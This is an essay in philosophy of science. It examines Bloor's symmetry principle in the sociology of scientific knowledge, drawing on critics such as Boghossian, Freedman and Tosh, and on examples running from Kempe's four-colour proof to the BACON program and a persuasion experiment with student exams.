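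His 1984 argument that epistemic factors are really social factors would give him a different reply, that both beliefs have social causes. The man with the seven virtues learned from the church how many there were, and the slave owner learned from other slave owners what to think of the people he enslaved. Both beliefs do have social causes, but the first man would have changed his mind if the church had taught him a different number, while the slave owner had ignored what the church taught him about equality.

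Bloor (2004), in *Sociology of scientific knowledge*, warns more generally that concern with how a rational scientist ought to behave can be an excuse for not asking how scientists actually work. Newton-Smith had made nearly the same complaint about Lakatos, and Newton-Smith's minimal accounts require historians to find out what people in the past actually wanted and believed. Bloor's warning applies to him only where he lets the quality of a person's reasons settle whether those reasons caused the belief.

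Newton-Smith jokingly asked why the Edinburgh sociologists didn't simply bribe their critics to agree, if there is no real distinction between propaganda and rational argument. He reports their reply that, as a matter of sociological fact, the rhetoric of argument is the best way to persuade academics. They were probably right, but that fact needs a causal explanation. A bribe would have given Newton-Smith a reason to say that he accepted the symmetry principle, but no reason to think it true, and he could hardly have come to believe it just because someone was paying him. Money can cause a belief, as it did in the slave owner, but usually only if the believer thinks the belief has some other cause.

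## What "the same types of cause" can mean

Newton-Smith explained the slave owner's belief by money and the other man's belief by the seven virtues. Whether these are two types of cause or one depends on how we sort causes. Suppose one clerk misses work because he has flu and another because he ate bad oysters. Their employer, who only has to decide about sick pay, is right to put both absences down to illness. A health inspector is also right to treat the two cases differently, because only the second can be traced to a restaurant.

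As Freedman points out, Bloor and Barnes never said how to classify causes. Critics and defenders have supplied their own classifications, and they often disagree about symmetry because they take it to demand different things.

### Four demands

Larry Laudan noticed in 1981 that Bloor's principle contains several others. *Boghossian on Constructivism about Rational Explanation* (Shahryari 2021) sets out Laudan's division. Bloor contrasted true beliefs with false ones, rational with irrational, and successful with unsuccessful, and each contrast has its own symmetry principle. One can accept symmetry between true and false beliefs but reject it between rational and irrational ones. Someone who thinks that good evidence explains why physicists believed Newton's mechanics, even though it is not strictly true, explains some false beliefs in the same way as true ones, but may still think that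 prejudices need a different explanation.

A rule about how to investigate also differs from a claim about what investigators will find. A coroner should not let her opinion of a dead man decide which causes of death she looks for, but it doesn't follow that good and bad men die of the same causes. She would have to examine the bodies to find out whether they do.

Bloor's original sentence reads like a claim about what investigators will find. In his 1979 reply, he asks investigators to use "the same resources" to explain the beliefs they accept and those they reject, which is a rule about how to investigate. This rule, methodological symmetry, covers the second and third demands in the table below. The table leaves out success because success concerns what happens after people have formed a belief.

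| Demand | Does it survive "she believed it because of the evidence"? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Every belief has causes. | Yes | Meeting the evidence was one of the causes of her belief. |
| The explainer's verdict on a belief's truth does not choose the kind of explanation (methodological symmetry about truth). | Yes | Evidence can mislead, so the same words can explain a false belief. |
| The explainer's verdict on a belief's rationality does not choose the kind of explanation (methodological symmetry about rationality). | Yes, if "because" gives her operative reason | The explainer finds out what convinced her, and can judge separately whether it was good enough. |
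| Rational and irrational beliefs have the same types of cause. | Only if the types are very broad | A wish or an interest may have caused somebody else's irrational belief, and few classifications put wishes and evidence together. |

The phrase "the same resources" could also express the fourth demand, if it meant that every explanation must use the same ingredients. But it can also mean that the same ingredients must be available for every explanation, as when a cook makes soup and cake from one kitchen and puts onions only in the soup. On this second reading, Bloor asks only that reasons, interests and everything else be available to explain any belief.

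### When a fact helps to explain belief in it

Steven Shapin's study of the Edinburgh phrenologists shows how the demand about truth works in practice. Kusch observes that Shapin did not sort their theory into true and false parts before explaining it. The phrenologists' social interests help explain why they adopted the theory as a whole, including the parts that scientists still accept.

Nick Tosh thinks that symmetry fails even for truth. In Kusch's account, Tosh argues about physics much as Newton-Smith argued about Isabel's chair. The physicist J. J. Thomson was roughly right about the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass, so we would expect the actual ratio to help explain how he reached his belief. If he had been badly wrong, the ratio he believed in could not have helped explain his belief, because electrons would not have had that ratio.

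Ian Hacking argued that we should not explain why people believe something by saying that it is true. A cosmologist might list many reasons for believing in the Big Bang, but the theory's truth would not be among them. Tosh replied that this confuses explanation with justification. The cosmologist cannot offer the theory's truth as a reason for believing it, but its truth may still help explain why she believes it.

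Tosh is right about that, but methodological symmetry still holds, as it did with the chair. A historian can ask what affected each physicist's readings and bring in the truth about electrons only when answering. The historian will find that the actual ratio affected Thomson's readings, and that both the ratio and a leak affected those of a physicist with a faulty vacuum pump.

Beliefs about the future need slightly different treatment, which Tosh allows for. Tomorrow's rain cannot cause today's forecast, but today's weather can cause both. If Ruth is right about AI, some feature of present systems may likewise help cause both her belief and the later catastrophe. A sociologist can trace her belief to what researchers wrote about those systems before deciding whether she is right.

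Jeff Kochan, who defends Bloor against Tosh and Lewens, wants a stricter rule. He says historians explaining how people came to believe in something may not use that thing in their explanation. If Jim comes out of the cave and says he saw Bigfoot, the historian cannot cite Bigfoot to explain why Jim thinks so. This is good advice when people are arguing about whether Bigfoot exists. But as a general rule, it would stop a psychologist from checking whether there was a chair under Isabel.

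In practice, sociologists are more moderate. Kusch notes that they question one scientific claim at a time and take the rest of science for granted. Someone studying how Millikan's claims about electrons became credible will talk freely about atoms and electric currents.

Tim Lewens accepts that facts can help to explain beliefs, but he also finds symmetry about truth easy to accept. He imagines two people with equally good eyesight, one looking into an ordinary room and the other into an Ames room, which has slanting walls but looks ordinary from one particular spot. Both believe that they are looking at an ordinary room, and only the first is right. The two beliefs have the same explanation at the level of what happens in their brains.

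### A belief held because it meets a norm

Freedman accepts much more of Bloor's view than most of his critics do. She agrees that people created norms of reasoning, as they created table manners, and that these norms could have been different. Her examples include the norms that people should not hold inconsistent beliefs and should accept what follows from their beliefs. She is also willing to suppose that a belief is rational only in the sense that it meets the norms of some community.

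She denies that symmetry follows. A convention can be local and still make people do things. One diner may chew with her mouth closed because she thinks it rude not to, while another may keep his closed because a surgeon has wired his jaw shut. Table manners are a human invention, but only the first diner is showing good manners.

In Freedman's own example, she gets out of bed, sees a bird on her windowsill and believes, without thinking about it, that a bird is there. The next day she considers whether she formed this belief reliably. She was wide awake, the sun was out, nothing blocked her view and she heard the bird chirp. She concludes that the belief was reliable, and now believes that there was a bird on the windowsill the day before.

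Both beliefs are about the same bird on the same morning, but Freedman counts them as two beliefs with different causal histories. The believer's eyesight is the most important part of explaining the first. The explanation of the second must also include her commitment to norms about reliable ways of forming beliefs because, Freedman argues, we cannot otherwise explain why she feels that she ought to hold it.

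The example shows that a norm can help cause a belief, but not that rational and irrational beliefs have different types of cause, because both beliefs in the example are rational, as Freedman herself says. A sailor who checks his weather forecast against fish entrails, as everyone in his port does, is also following a norm. His commitment to it may work in his mind just as Freedman's does in hers.

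Freedman gives another example, in which people outside the community would reject its norms. A woman she knows, a Jehovah's Witness, was raped by a man she had had a drink with. Other survivors told the woman that she was in no way responsible. Her friends, parents and religious community said that she was, because their religion forbade drinking and flirting. The woman weighed both views and blamed herself, because no other explanation made sense to her. Freedman says that the community's norms were arguably decisive, and that an explanation of the woman's belief would be incomplete without them.

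Freedman says that the explanation in such a case depends on how the woman, her society and "us", the explainers, evaluate the belief. But only the first two evaluations affected her, since ours came after she had formed the belief. The case therefore violates neither the second nor the third demand, because we can cite the norms whether or not we think they are good.

Freedman's special type of cause is also narrower than an operative reason. When she first saw the bird, she already believed it was there because of good evidence, without thinking about any norm. Likewise, Ruth accepted some premises, saw what followed and believed it, perhaps without ever asking whether she was reasoning as she should. A commitment to a norm may be a distinct type of cause, but that would not settle the question about reasons in general.

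Her more general challenge is harder to answer. She asks how a commitment to a norm of reasoning could be the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug. The only similarity she can find is that all these causes are social, which she thinks explains almost nothing about why people believe what they do.

A defender of Bloor can reply that broad types of cause are sometimes useful. Gravity explains both why apples fall and why the moon stays in orbit, and physics would be worse if it treated these as different types of cause. But gravity is a useful type because one theory explains how it works in both cases. "Social cause" would be similarly useful if a theory described how norms and grudges produce beliefs and predicted something about both. Bloor begins to describe how norms do this in his remarks about training and convention, but he says little about grudges. It is also unclear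 how a drug counts as a social cause, and Bloor accepts in his first tenet that some causes of belief are not social.

### Boghossian's case against symmetry about rationality

Paul Boghossian's *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) distinguishes symmetry about truth from symmetry about rationality and argues against the second. A jury, for example, may convict an innocent man because the police have skilfully forged his fingerprints. The jurors' belief is false, but the evidence explains it, as it would explain a correct verdict. The evidence does not explain the belief of a different jury that convicts him because of his accent.

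Boghossian begins from what he calls the classical picture of knowledge. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, part of this picture is that exposure to the evidence alone can, in appropriate circumstances, explain why people believe something. He considers two views that deny this. The strong view is that reasons never help to cause beliefs. The weak view is that reasons can help, but people's needs and interests must always be part of the explanation too.

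Shahryari traces the strong view to Bloor's principle, although the principle doesn't mention interests, and uses Laudan to supply the missing steps. If rational and irrational beliefs must have the same types of cause, then either reasons explain both or social factors do. Reasons cannot explain prejudices, so social factors must explain both kinds of belief.

Boghossian has three objections to this conclusion, which Shahryari summarises:

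1. Reasons are experiences and thoughts that stand in the right relation to a belief to justify it, and nothing prevents experiences and thoughts from causing beliefs.
2. If reasons never cause beliefs, we lose the distinction between a belief that rests on a justification and one that rests only on prejudice.
3. If reasons never cause beliefs, nobody can be justified in believing the symmetry principle either.

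The first objection is sound, and Davidson's argument further supports it. The second is also sound, as long as the distinction is about what a belief rests on. We could still say that one juror had good evidence available and another did not, but we could no longer say that the evidence convinced either of them.

The third objection implies only that nobody's belief in the symmetry principle rests on the reasons for it. Those reasons might be excellent even if they had never convinced anybody, just as there were fingerprints in front of the juror who listened only to the accent. This would still be awkward for Bloor, who published arguments for the principle and presumably hoped they would persuade people. He could say, as he told Briatte, that his training caused his own belief, but he would still have to explain the purpose of those arguments.

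All three objections assume that symmetry excludes reasons. Shahryari replies that Bloor counted reasons as social causes, so he never had to choose between the two. This defends Bloor against the charge that he ignored evidence, but Shahryari (2021) argues elsewhere that counting reasons as social causes conflicts with Bloor's complaint about asymmetrical histories.

Barbara Herrnstein Smith made a similar protest about an earlier commentary by Boghossian, which said that almost all sociologists of science think only political interests move people to believe things. In *Reply to an Analytic Philosopher*, she called this "either seriously ignorant or seriously irresponsible". She thought that when traditional philosophers are told that a belief is not just a matter of transparent evidence, they tend to mishear this as the claim that it is only a matter of political interests. Bloor's first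 tenet supports her in his case, because it mentions causes that are not social.

A more recent defence is less relevant here. Esmkhani (2024), in *The strengths of social constructivism*, argues that Boghossian mostly attacks relativism, the view that standards of reasoning have authority only within the context that produced them. Social constructivists are committed only to the view that knowledge depends on society, which could be true even if every society had the same standards. The distinction is a good one and helps explain how Freedman can discuss symmetry separately from relativism. But Esmkhani's evidence for the charge comes from Boghossian's chapters on what justifies a belief, while the argument about symmetry is in a later chapter and concerns what causes a belief.

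The weak view that interests must always come into the explanation is harder to judge because of the word "alone" in the classical picture. The argument alone cannot explain why Ruth believes its conclusion and Martin does not. But if we ask why Ruth believes it today when she had never thought about it last week, the argument may be all the explanation we need. Her education and her grasp of English are still causes, but they were there last week too. So whether the classical picture is right can depend on which question we ask. And even where something besides the evidence must come in, it need not be an interest, since Martin may simply have known more about engineering.

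According to one reviewer, absolute standards of good reasoning would matter little to Boghossian if good reasons could never move anyone to believe anything. John Searle, who reviewed Boghossian's book in The New York Review of Books, was puzzled by this concern. He argued that if a belief meets rational standards, whatever else inclined people towards it makes no difference to its truth or justification. He thought that how far people reach their beliefs by weighing evidence is "a factual question" that philosophical argument cannot settle.

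Searle is right that this is a factual question, but it matters more than he suggests. Whether the jurors listened to the evidence may not affect the defendant's guilt, but it affects how much confidence anyone should have in their verdict. And if the question is factual, neither a principle like Bloor's nor an argument like Boghossian's can settle it. In his fourth demand, Bloor says in advance that the causes of rational and irrational beliefs will be of the same types. A historian might adopt this as a working assumption, to avoid giving up the search too early, but must be prepared to drop it.

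### How to sort causes

Nola complains that the opposition between rational and causal explanations is false. If reasons are causes, Nola is right, and Bloor cannot object that rational explanations leave out causes. Nola thinks this makes trouble for the programme, since an accurate explanation may then cite an argument as a cause of Ruth's belief and savings as a cause of Martin's disbelief. Bloor would ask why Ruth found the argument convincing, but the answer would only add to the causes of her belief. The argument would still be one of them, and it would still be a different type of cause from Martin's savings.

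How different these causes are depends on why we are classifying them. Someone who wants to know why people hold a belief usually also wants to know what would change their minds, so it makes sense to group causes by what the belief responds to. If the argument convinced Ruth, her belief responds to flaws in the argument, whereas if Martin's savings keep him from worrying, his disbelief responds to his bank balance. This classification puts reasons and interests in different types, and it requires no verdict on AI or on whether Ruth's reasons are good.

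A classification that separates reasons from other causes does not always put rational and irrational beliefs in different types, because "rational" has several meanings. Laudan mentions a sense in which people hold a rational belief because of their reasons for it, while an irrational belief has psychological or economic causes instead. In this sense, the fourth demand is false by definition on any such classification, so historical evidence isn't needed to show that it is false and couldn't show otherwise.

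If a rational belief is one that good reasons support, whatever caused it, then reasons are among the causes of both rational and irrational beliefs, and so are interests. The juror who listened to the accent has a rational belief with a bad cause. The gambler who expects red after six blacks has an irrational belief, but he reached it by reasoning from something he had seen. This gives Bloor some support, because no type of cause belongs only to the beliefs that deserve approval, even though two particular beliefs may have different types of cause.

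Philosophers who define justification by reliability use a third sense. The same process in the brain produces the beliefs about the Ames room and the ordinary room, but Lewens counts only the belief about the ordinary room as justified, because eyesight is unreliable in the Ames room. He adds that a person's reliability can depend on her community. A traveller who believes what strangers tell her forms mostly true beliefs in an honest town and mostly false ones in a town of liars, without changing her habits. In this sense, justified and unjustified beliefs often have the same types of cause.

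Lewens therefore finds little to reject in Bloor's four tenets. Scientific realists, who think that successful theories are at least roughly true, also want causal explanations of beliefs. They can agree that social causes are often at work, though these usually act earlier than the evidence does, as Ruth's education shaped her later response to the argument. Lewens reads the symmetry tenet as requiring historians to explain true and false beliefs with "the same family of explanatory concepts", but not with identical explanations.

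Even if realists can accept all this, the principle is worth stating, because Laudan's rule for sociologists broke it, and so did the historians who looked for hero-worship only among the people who rejected Thomas Young's theory of light. Under the weak reading, those historians would also have to ask whether Young's few supporters had heroes of their own, though the answer might be no.

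## Whether a sound argument explains more than a persuasive one

A historian can say that the argument about AI convinced Ruth without saying whether it is a good argument. Many people who agree with Ruth would think this leaves out the main thing, which is that she believes the conclusion because the argument is sound, meaning that its premises are true and support the conclusion. An argument is persuasive if it leads people to believe its conclusion, and plenty of arguments are persuasive without being sound.

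In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted the proof until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. The theorem is true, but nobody had a correct proof until 1976. A mathematician who believed the theorem in 1885 because of Kempe's proof therefore had a true belief but an unsound argument for it. She believed the theorem because she had read a proof and found it convincing. The same explanation applies to someone who believed another theorem after reading a correct proof.

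A historian writing in 1889 might have said that mathematicians believed the four-colour theorem because Kempe's proof was sound. A year later, when Heawood published an error in the proof, the historian would have had to withdraw this explanation, although nobody had learned anything new about those mathematicians. Historians sometimes get causes wrong, so the case does not rule out that soundness can explain a belief, but saying that it does is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

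### Eighty percent and thirty percent

Suppose a magazine prints 200 short arguments, half of them sound, and a different person reads each one. The readers accept 80 percent of the sound arguments and 30 percent of the flawed ones.

| | Sound | Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 80 | 30 |
| Rejected | 20 | 70 |

Soundness raises the rate of acceptance by 50 percentage points, and about 73 percent of the accepted arguments are sound (80 out of 110).

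The 80 readers who accepted a sound argument believe its conclusion because they accepted the argument, and the same is true of the 30 who accepted a flawed one. Once we know that a reader accepted an argument, its soundness adds nothing to the explanation of her belief. Philosophers of science would say that her acceptance "screens off" the soundness.

Soundness may still help to explain why she accepted the argument. Suppose the editor had slipped a mistake into one step of each sound argument, changing as little of the wording as possible, and readers had then accepted only 30 percent of them. If no reader would accept the flawed version of an argument but reject the sound one, 30 of the 80 readers would have accepted theirs anyway, and the other 50 accepted it only because the mistake wasn't there. "Because it was sound" would then be true of 50 of the 80, though the totals don't reveal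 which ones. Without such a test, the gap of 50 points could mislead us, because the sound arguments may also be more clearly written and readers may be responding to that.

Suppose a magazine prints equal numbers of sound and flawed arguments, and readers accept 60 percent of each kind. Soundness would not explain why they accepted the arguments they did, because half of the accepted arguments would be sound, the same share as in the magazine. Some readers could still truthfully say that a sound argument had convinced them, but a flawed one would have been just as likely to convince them.

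The 73 percent figure also depends on what the magazine prints. If only one argument in ten were sound, the same readers would accept 16 sound arguments and 54 flawed ones, so only about 23 percent of the arguments they accepted would be sound. Kusch makes a similar point in his reply to Lewens. Jones judges from a distance that a building is a barn. This method is reliable in a county with ten barns and one fake barn front, but unreliable in the wider province, which has ten barns and ninety fakes. In the state as a whole, the proportions are reversed again. Kusch concludes that reliability is not a natural fact, because somebody has to choose the area. That goes too far, since once the county is chosen, the number of fakes in it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The gap between 80 and 30 percent, which is what matters for explaining acceptance, also stays the same whatever the magazine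 prints.

Even if people accept sound arguments more often than flawed ones, this doesn't show that every believer weighed the arguments. Imagine a hundred people who never read the magazine but accept whatever a careful friend accepts. If she accepts 80 percent of the sound arguments and 30 percent of the flawed ones, so do they. The soundness of an argument then helps to explain their belief, although the immediate cause is trust in a friend, which Bloor would count as a social cause. The philosopher David Papineau, whose 1988 paper Kusch discusses, argued that science would not be a reliable route to truth if *only* social factors produced scientists' beliefs. The word "only" matters because the hundred people's trust is a social factor, yet it leads them to the truth more often than not because their friend checks the arguments.

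### Why the calculator shows 12

It is still odd to call soundness a cause. Readers see ink on paper, remember some facts and forget others, and it is hard to find a point at which soundness could act on them. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued that a property can explain an effect without acting on anything. In one example, a closed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. Certain fast-moving molecules broke the glass, but if they hadn't, others would have, since boiling water contains plenty of them. The boiling explains the crack by ensuring that something in the flask would cause one. Jackson and Pettit called this a program explanation, because a computer program likewise ensures that a machine does something, while the circuits physically produce the result.

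A calculator shows 12 when someone enters 7 + 5. An engineer could trace the current through the chip and explain why each part of the display lit up. But a calculator with a different chip would also have shown 12, and so would a mechanical adding machine, because their makers designed all of them to add, and 7 + 5 = 12. This arithmetic fact ensures that some process in a machine that adds will produce a 12, even though the fact itself doesn't move the current.

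One can test whether a calculator shows 12 for 7 + 5 because 12 is the right answer by entering other numbers. The sum of 7 and 5 itself can't be varied, since it could not have been 13. A working calculator shows 13 for 7 + 6, while one stuck at 12 still shows 12, so the stuck calculator's answer to 7 + 5 is right but isn't explained by being right.

Soundness could explain acceptance in much the same way. An economist may check an argument's figures, a lawyer its definitions and a logician its steps. A sound argument has no mistakes for any of them to find, so we can expect all three to accept it without knowing what each one checked. "Ensures" is too strong, since 20 readers in the example rejected a sound argument. Readers sometimes see mistakes that aren't there, or stop reading halfway. Other properties can work like this too. Gamblers in many casinos make the same mistake about runs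 of black, and someone who knows this can predict what they will believe without knowing what each gambler was thinking.

Ylikoski (2001) argues in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation* that a program explanation and a detailed account of the process explain slightly different things. On this view, the circuit explains why these parts of the display lit up at this moment, and the arithmetic explains why the calculator showed 12 rather than 13. So a sociologist who traces how Ruth came to accept the argument and a philosopher who says she accepted it because it was sound could both be right.

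The philosopher's explanation relies on a verdict about the argument, much as Newton-Smith's endorsing accounts of progress rely on verdicts about theories. An engineer can explain a good calculator and a faulty one by the same electronics, but she can add only of the good one that it shows 12 because that is the sum. Judging the answer correct isn't enough to establish this, because the stuck calculator was right too, so she has to try other sums. Similarly, anyone who says that Ruth believes because the argument is sound has to find out how Ruth responds to flawed arguments.

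### The tortoise and the circle

A calculator adds because somebody built it to add. In a dialogue published in 1895, Lewis Carroll describes a tortoise who lacks the corresponding habit of drawing conclusions from premises he accepts. Achilles shows him two premises: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The tortoise accepts both, but not the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise grants this and has Achilles write it down as a third premise, but still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles then has to add a premise that the first three are enough, then another, and he is still writing months later.

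The tortoise doesn't accept the conclusion, however sound the argument is. One of Freedman's norms of good reasoning is that someone who accepts a statement, and accepts that it entails another, ought to accept the second. But the tortoise could agree with this norm and have Achilles add it to the notebook. He would still have to draw the conclusion, and another belief doesn't do that for him. Soundness can therefore explain acceptance only among readers who already tend to draw such conclusions, and Bloor can fairly ask where that tendency comes from.

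In their 1982 paper, Barnes and Bloor argued that every justification of deduction is circular, and that its authority is therefore something for a sociologist to explain. Suppose someone defends a form of inference by saying that valid inferences never lead from truths to a falsehood, that this form is valid, and that it will therefore never do so. This defence is itself a deduction, so it can convince only people who already accept deduction.

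Any justification of deduction is circular. That is a problem for someone trying to convince Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who accepts an argument's premises but refuses to draw the conclusion, but it doesn't prevent anyone from explaining what other people believe. Similarly, nobody can show that eyesight is trustworthy without using it, yet a person can believe there is a chair under her partly because she sees it.

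Convention need not be the only cause of people's logical habits either. The logician Arthur Prior invented a word, "tonk", with two rules. The first lets one infer "A tonk B" from A, whatever B is, and the second lets one infer B from "A tonk B". So from "it is raining" one can infer "it is raining tonk the bank is open", and from that, "the bank is open". A community could adopt these rules as easily as a new way of setting the table, but its members could not then tell from their beliefs which banks were open.

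Bloor's examples of people who see what an argument implies but don't accept the conclusion are harder to answer. One of them, in *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, concerns the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the 1920s. The Azande held that a man inherits witchcraft from his father, and that the men of a clan are all related through the male line. If one man is a witch, it seems to follow that every man in his clan is. The Azande could see the sense of this but did not accept it. Bloor compared them with people in his own society who think that a murderer is someone who deliberately kills, and who know that bomber pilots deliberately kill, but who don't conclude that bomber pilots are murderers. These people distinguish murder from killing in war.

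Bloor used such cases to argue that people negotiate what follows from what, and that logic does not compel them. A valid argument can't force anyone to accept its conclusion, because they can always give up a premise. But people who distinguish murder from killing in war do so because they have noticed that their original definition leads to a conclusion they reject, and they would not have needed the distinction otherwise. The logic of the argument explains why they had to change something, while their attitude to the armed forces may explain why they changed the definition rather than their opinion of pilots. Martin may likewise have had no objection to the premise that companies will build systems more capable than people until he saw the conclusion it supported.

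### A program that finds Kepler's law

Peter Slezak argued in 1989 that computers had refuted the strong programme by experiment. A computer has no class interests or supervisor to please, yet some programs could find scientific laws in tables of data. The best known, BACON, by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues, rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion.

BACON searched for a combination of quantities that stayed constant. If two quantities rose together, it divided one by the other, and if one rose while the other fell, it multiplied them. The table shows how this works for three imaginary planets with simple numbers. D is a planet's distance from the sun, and P is the time the planet takes to orbit it.

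| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

The program is given each planet's distance from the sun (D) and the time it takes to complete an orbit (P). D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law. Slezak concluded that a program can get from evidence to a theory by reasoning alone, without any social cause, and that the sociologists' account of scientists is therefore false.

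One objection is that people had done much of the work beforehand. They told the program to consider distances and times but not the planets' colours, and they gave it measurements that somebody had already decided to trust. Kepler also had trustworthy measurements, from the astronomer Tycho Brahe, but nobody had picked out the relevant quantities for him. The program also contained no knowledge about planets, and only the people who read its output understood D³/P² as a law of astronomy.

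Bloor himself answered in his 1991 afterword that knowledge always has a social component, but never only that. The social component need not trigger every change of belief, and may just be a background condition. If so, BACON does not undermine his position. Sociologists need some account of how individuals reason, and a program may help to provide it, while social causes help to explain why anyone collected those measurements or cared about the result.

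This is consistent with Bloor's first tenet, and Slezak was wrong if he thought the strong programme left no room for individual reasoning. But the background condition Bloor appeals to is present whatever the data are, so it can't explain why the program produced this formula and not another. To explain that, we have to look at the data and the rules, just as Newton-Smith's historian had to look at the seven virtues and not at the man's interest in survival.

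The same kind of search can also go wrong without any change in its causes. In the eighteenth century the astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode publicised a simple numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the sun. Uranus fitted the pattern when William Herschel discovered it in 1781, and so did Ceres, the first known asteroid, in 1801. Neptune did not fit, because the pattern puts the next planet nearly 39 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, and Neptune is only about 30 times as far. A program with suitable rules could have found this pattern in the measurements of 1801 the same way BACON found Kepler's law. Its reasoning would explain both results equally well, although most astronomers now think that Kepler's result is a law and that the Titius-Bode pattern is a coincidence.

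### Which difference needs explaining

According to a well-known story, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, say, bakeries.

A contrastive explanation explains why one thing happened instead of another that would have excluded it, by citing what made the difference. Ylikoski holds that every causal explanation is contrastive. People seldom state the alternative, but they don't choose it at random. Bloor observed that in daily life we ask why a car crashed but not why traffic is flowing normally (recounted in Salkım 2018, *Contrastive Evaluation of Explanations in Studies of Scientific Knowledge*). He wanted sociologists to give up this habit of asking only about what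 goes wrong. The fact that there are no witches doesn't determine whether a particular group of people will believe in them.

The quarrel over Millikan and Ehrenhaft also arose from the choice of contrast. Millikan sprayed tiny drops of oil between two charged plates and worked out the charge on each drop from how it moved. He left some drops out of his published results, and Salkım notes that Millikan sometimes wrote only "Something went wrong" beside a measurement. The historian Gerald Holton thought Millikan had kept the results closest to the ones he wanted. Allan Franklin replied that the omitted drops would have given a similar answer.

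Bloor left electrons out of his explanation of why Millikan believed in a smallest charge when Ehrenhaft didn't, and Lewens and Tosh objected. Whether electrons make a difference depends on the question. If we ask why Millikan arrived at roughly the figure he did and not half of it, the electron's charge is surely part of the answer, because his drops would have moved differently if the charge were half as large. Tosh didn't claim it was the whole answer.

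Kusch sides with Bloor on Bloor's own question. He notes that Millikan and Ehrenhaft shared their data and even recalculated each other's results, so they disagreed about how to interpret the same evidence. In his version of the Bigfoot example, modified to match this case, neither Jim nor John has ever seen Bigfoot, but both have examined some droppings, which only Jim attributes to Bigfoot. Even if Bigfoot did leave them, that doesn't explain why the two men disagree. Bigfoot does explain the disagreement in Lewens's original example, where only Jim went into the cave. Barnes and Bloor had already written in 1982 that "any differential exposure to reality must be allowed for". If Tosh is right that differences between Millikan's and Ehrenhaft's apparatus mattered, then their disagreement came partly from different exposure to reality and partly from different interpretations of the same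 evidence.

Tosh (2006), in *Science, truth and history, Part I*, also questioned why historians should leave out modern knowledge. Many now write from the point of view of the people they study and don't use anything those people couldn't have known to explain events. Tosh thought that this practice can make for better reading and teaching, but that sociologists were mistaken to base it on relativism. That position is reasonable, because a narrator can improve a story by withholding a cause, as detective stories withhold the murderer's identity, without changing what the cause was.

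Kochan (2010), in *Contrastive Explanation and the 'Strong Programme' in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that Tosh and Lewens had misunderstood what sociologists were trying to do, and that their own scientific realism put the greater restriction on what historians could explain. He also argued that their explanations were not really contrastive. Suppose we ask why Ruth has a bicycle instead of a car. "Her aunt gave her a bicycle, and she never learned to drive" separately explains why she has a bicycle and why she doesn't have a car. "She could only afford a bicycle" gives a single fact that made the difference. Kochan thought Tosh and Lewens had given the first sort of answer, by explaining why a scientist held one belief and then why he didn't hold another.

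This may be a fair criticism of how they described their explanations, but it doesn't weaken their case much. They could stop calling the explanations contrastive and still say that electrons help to explain why Millikan believed in electrons, which Bloor himself accepted. Kochan's other charge would be serious if realists insisted that every explanation of a scientific belief must mention the facts the belief is about, but Lewens and Tosh asked only to be allowed to mention them.

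Salkım proposes a "contrastive symmetry", under which researchers would compare types of explanation by the contrasts they address. Something like this is needed because the choice of contrast can bring back the habit Bloor complained about. Ruth and Martin read the same argument, so its soundness can't explain why she accepted it and he did not. But its soundness may explain why Ruth accepted this argument and rejected a flawed one she read the week before. Suppose an admirer of the argument asks why Ruth accepted it and not the flawed one, and then why Martin, unlike Ruth, was not convinced. The first question invites an answer about the argument and the second an answer about Martin. The admirer will end up explaining her belief by the argument's merits and his disbelief by his psychology, and may never notice that the two questions used different contrasts.

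## Experiments and surveys on whether arguments change beliefs

If arguments cause beliefs, people who read a good argument should come to believe its conclusion more often than similar people who read a bad one or none. Psychologists can test this by giving people different reasons and comparing what they believe afterwards, which historians can't do with Newton's contemporaries.

The people being compared have to be similar, though. Suppose a pollster finds that 60 percent of those who have read the argument about AI are worried, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. The argument may have worried them, but Ruth read it because she thought a friend had recommended it, and people with worried friends might worry more even without reading it. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads the argument. With enough people, both groups will contain about the same share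 of engineers, investors in AI companies and people with worried friends, so a large difference in their later beliefs very probably comes from the reading.

Such an experiment can show that an argument changed beliefs within a group, but not that it changed Ruth's. If 20 in 100 people believe the conclusion without reading the argument and 35 in 100 believe it after reading, the argument made the difference for at least 15 in 100 readers, but nobody can tell which ones. The result also doesn't show that these readers followed the reasoning, since the argument may have frightened them into believing the conclusion. To find out, experimenters have to weaken the argument or remove its evidence while keeping everything else the same.

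### An exam that students might have to take

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman played 145 students at the University of Missouri recordings proposing that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Half heard strong arguments, such as the claim that these exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The rest heard weak ones, such as the claim that a friend of the message's author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

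The experimenters also told some students that the proposal came from a national commission under a Princeton professor, and others that it came from a class at a local high school. They told half of the students that the change might take effect the next year, and the other half that it might take effect in ten years, long after they would have left.

The table gives the students' average agreement with the proposal. One unit is roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. A separate group of 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

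| When the exam might start, and who proposed it | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year, school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| In ten years, school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

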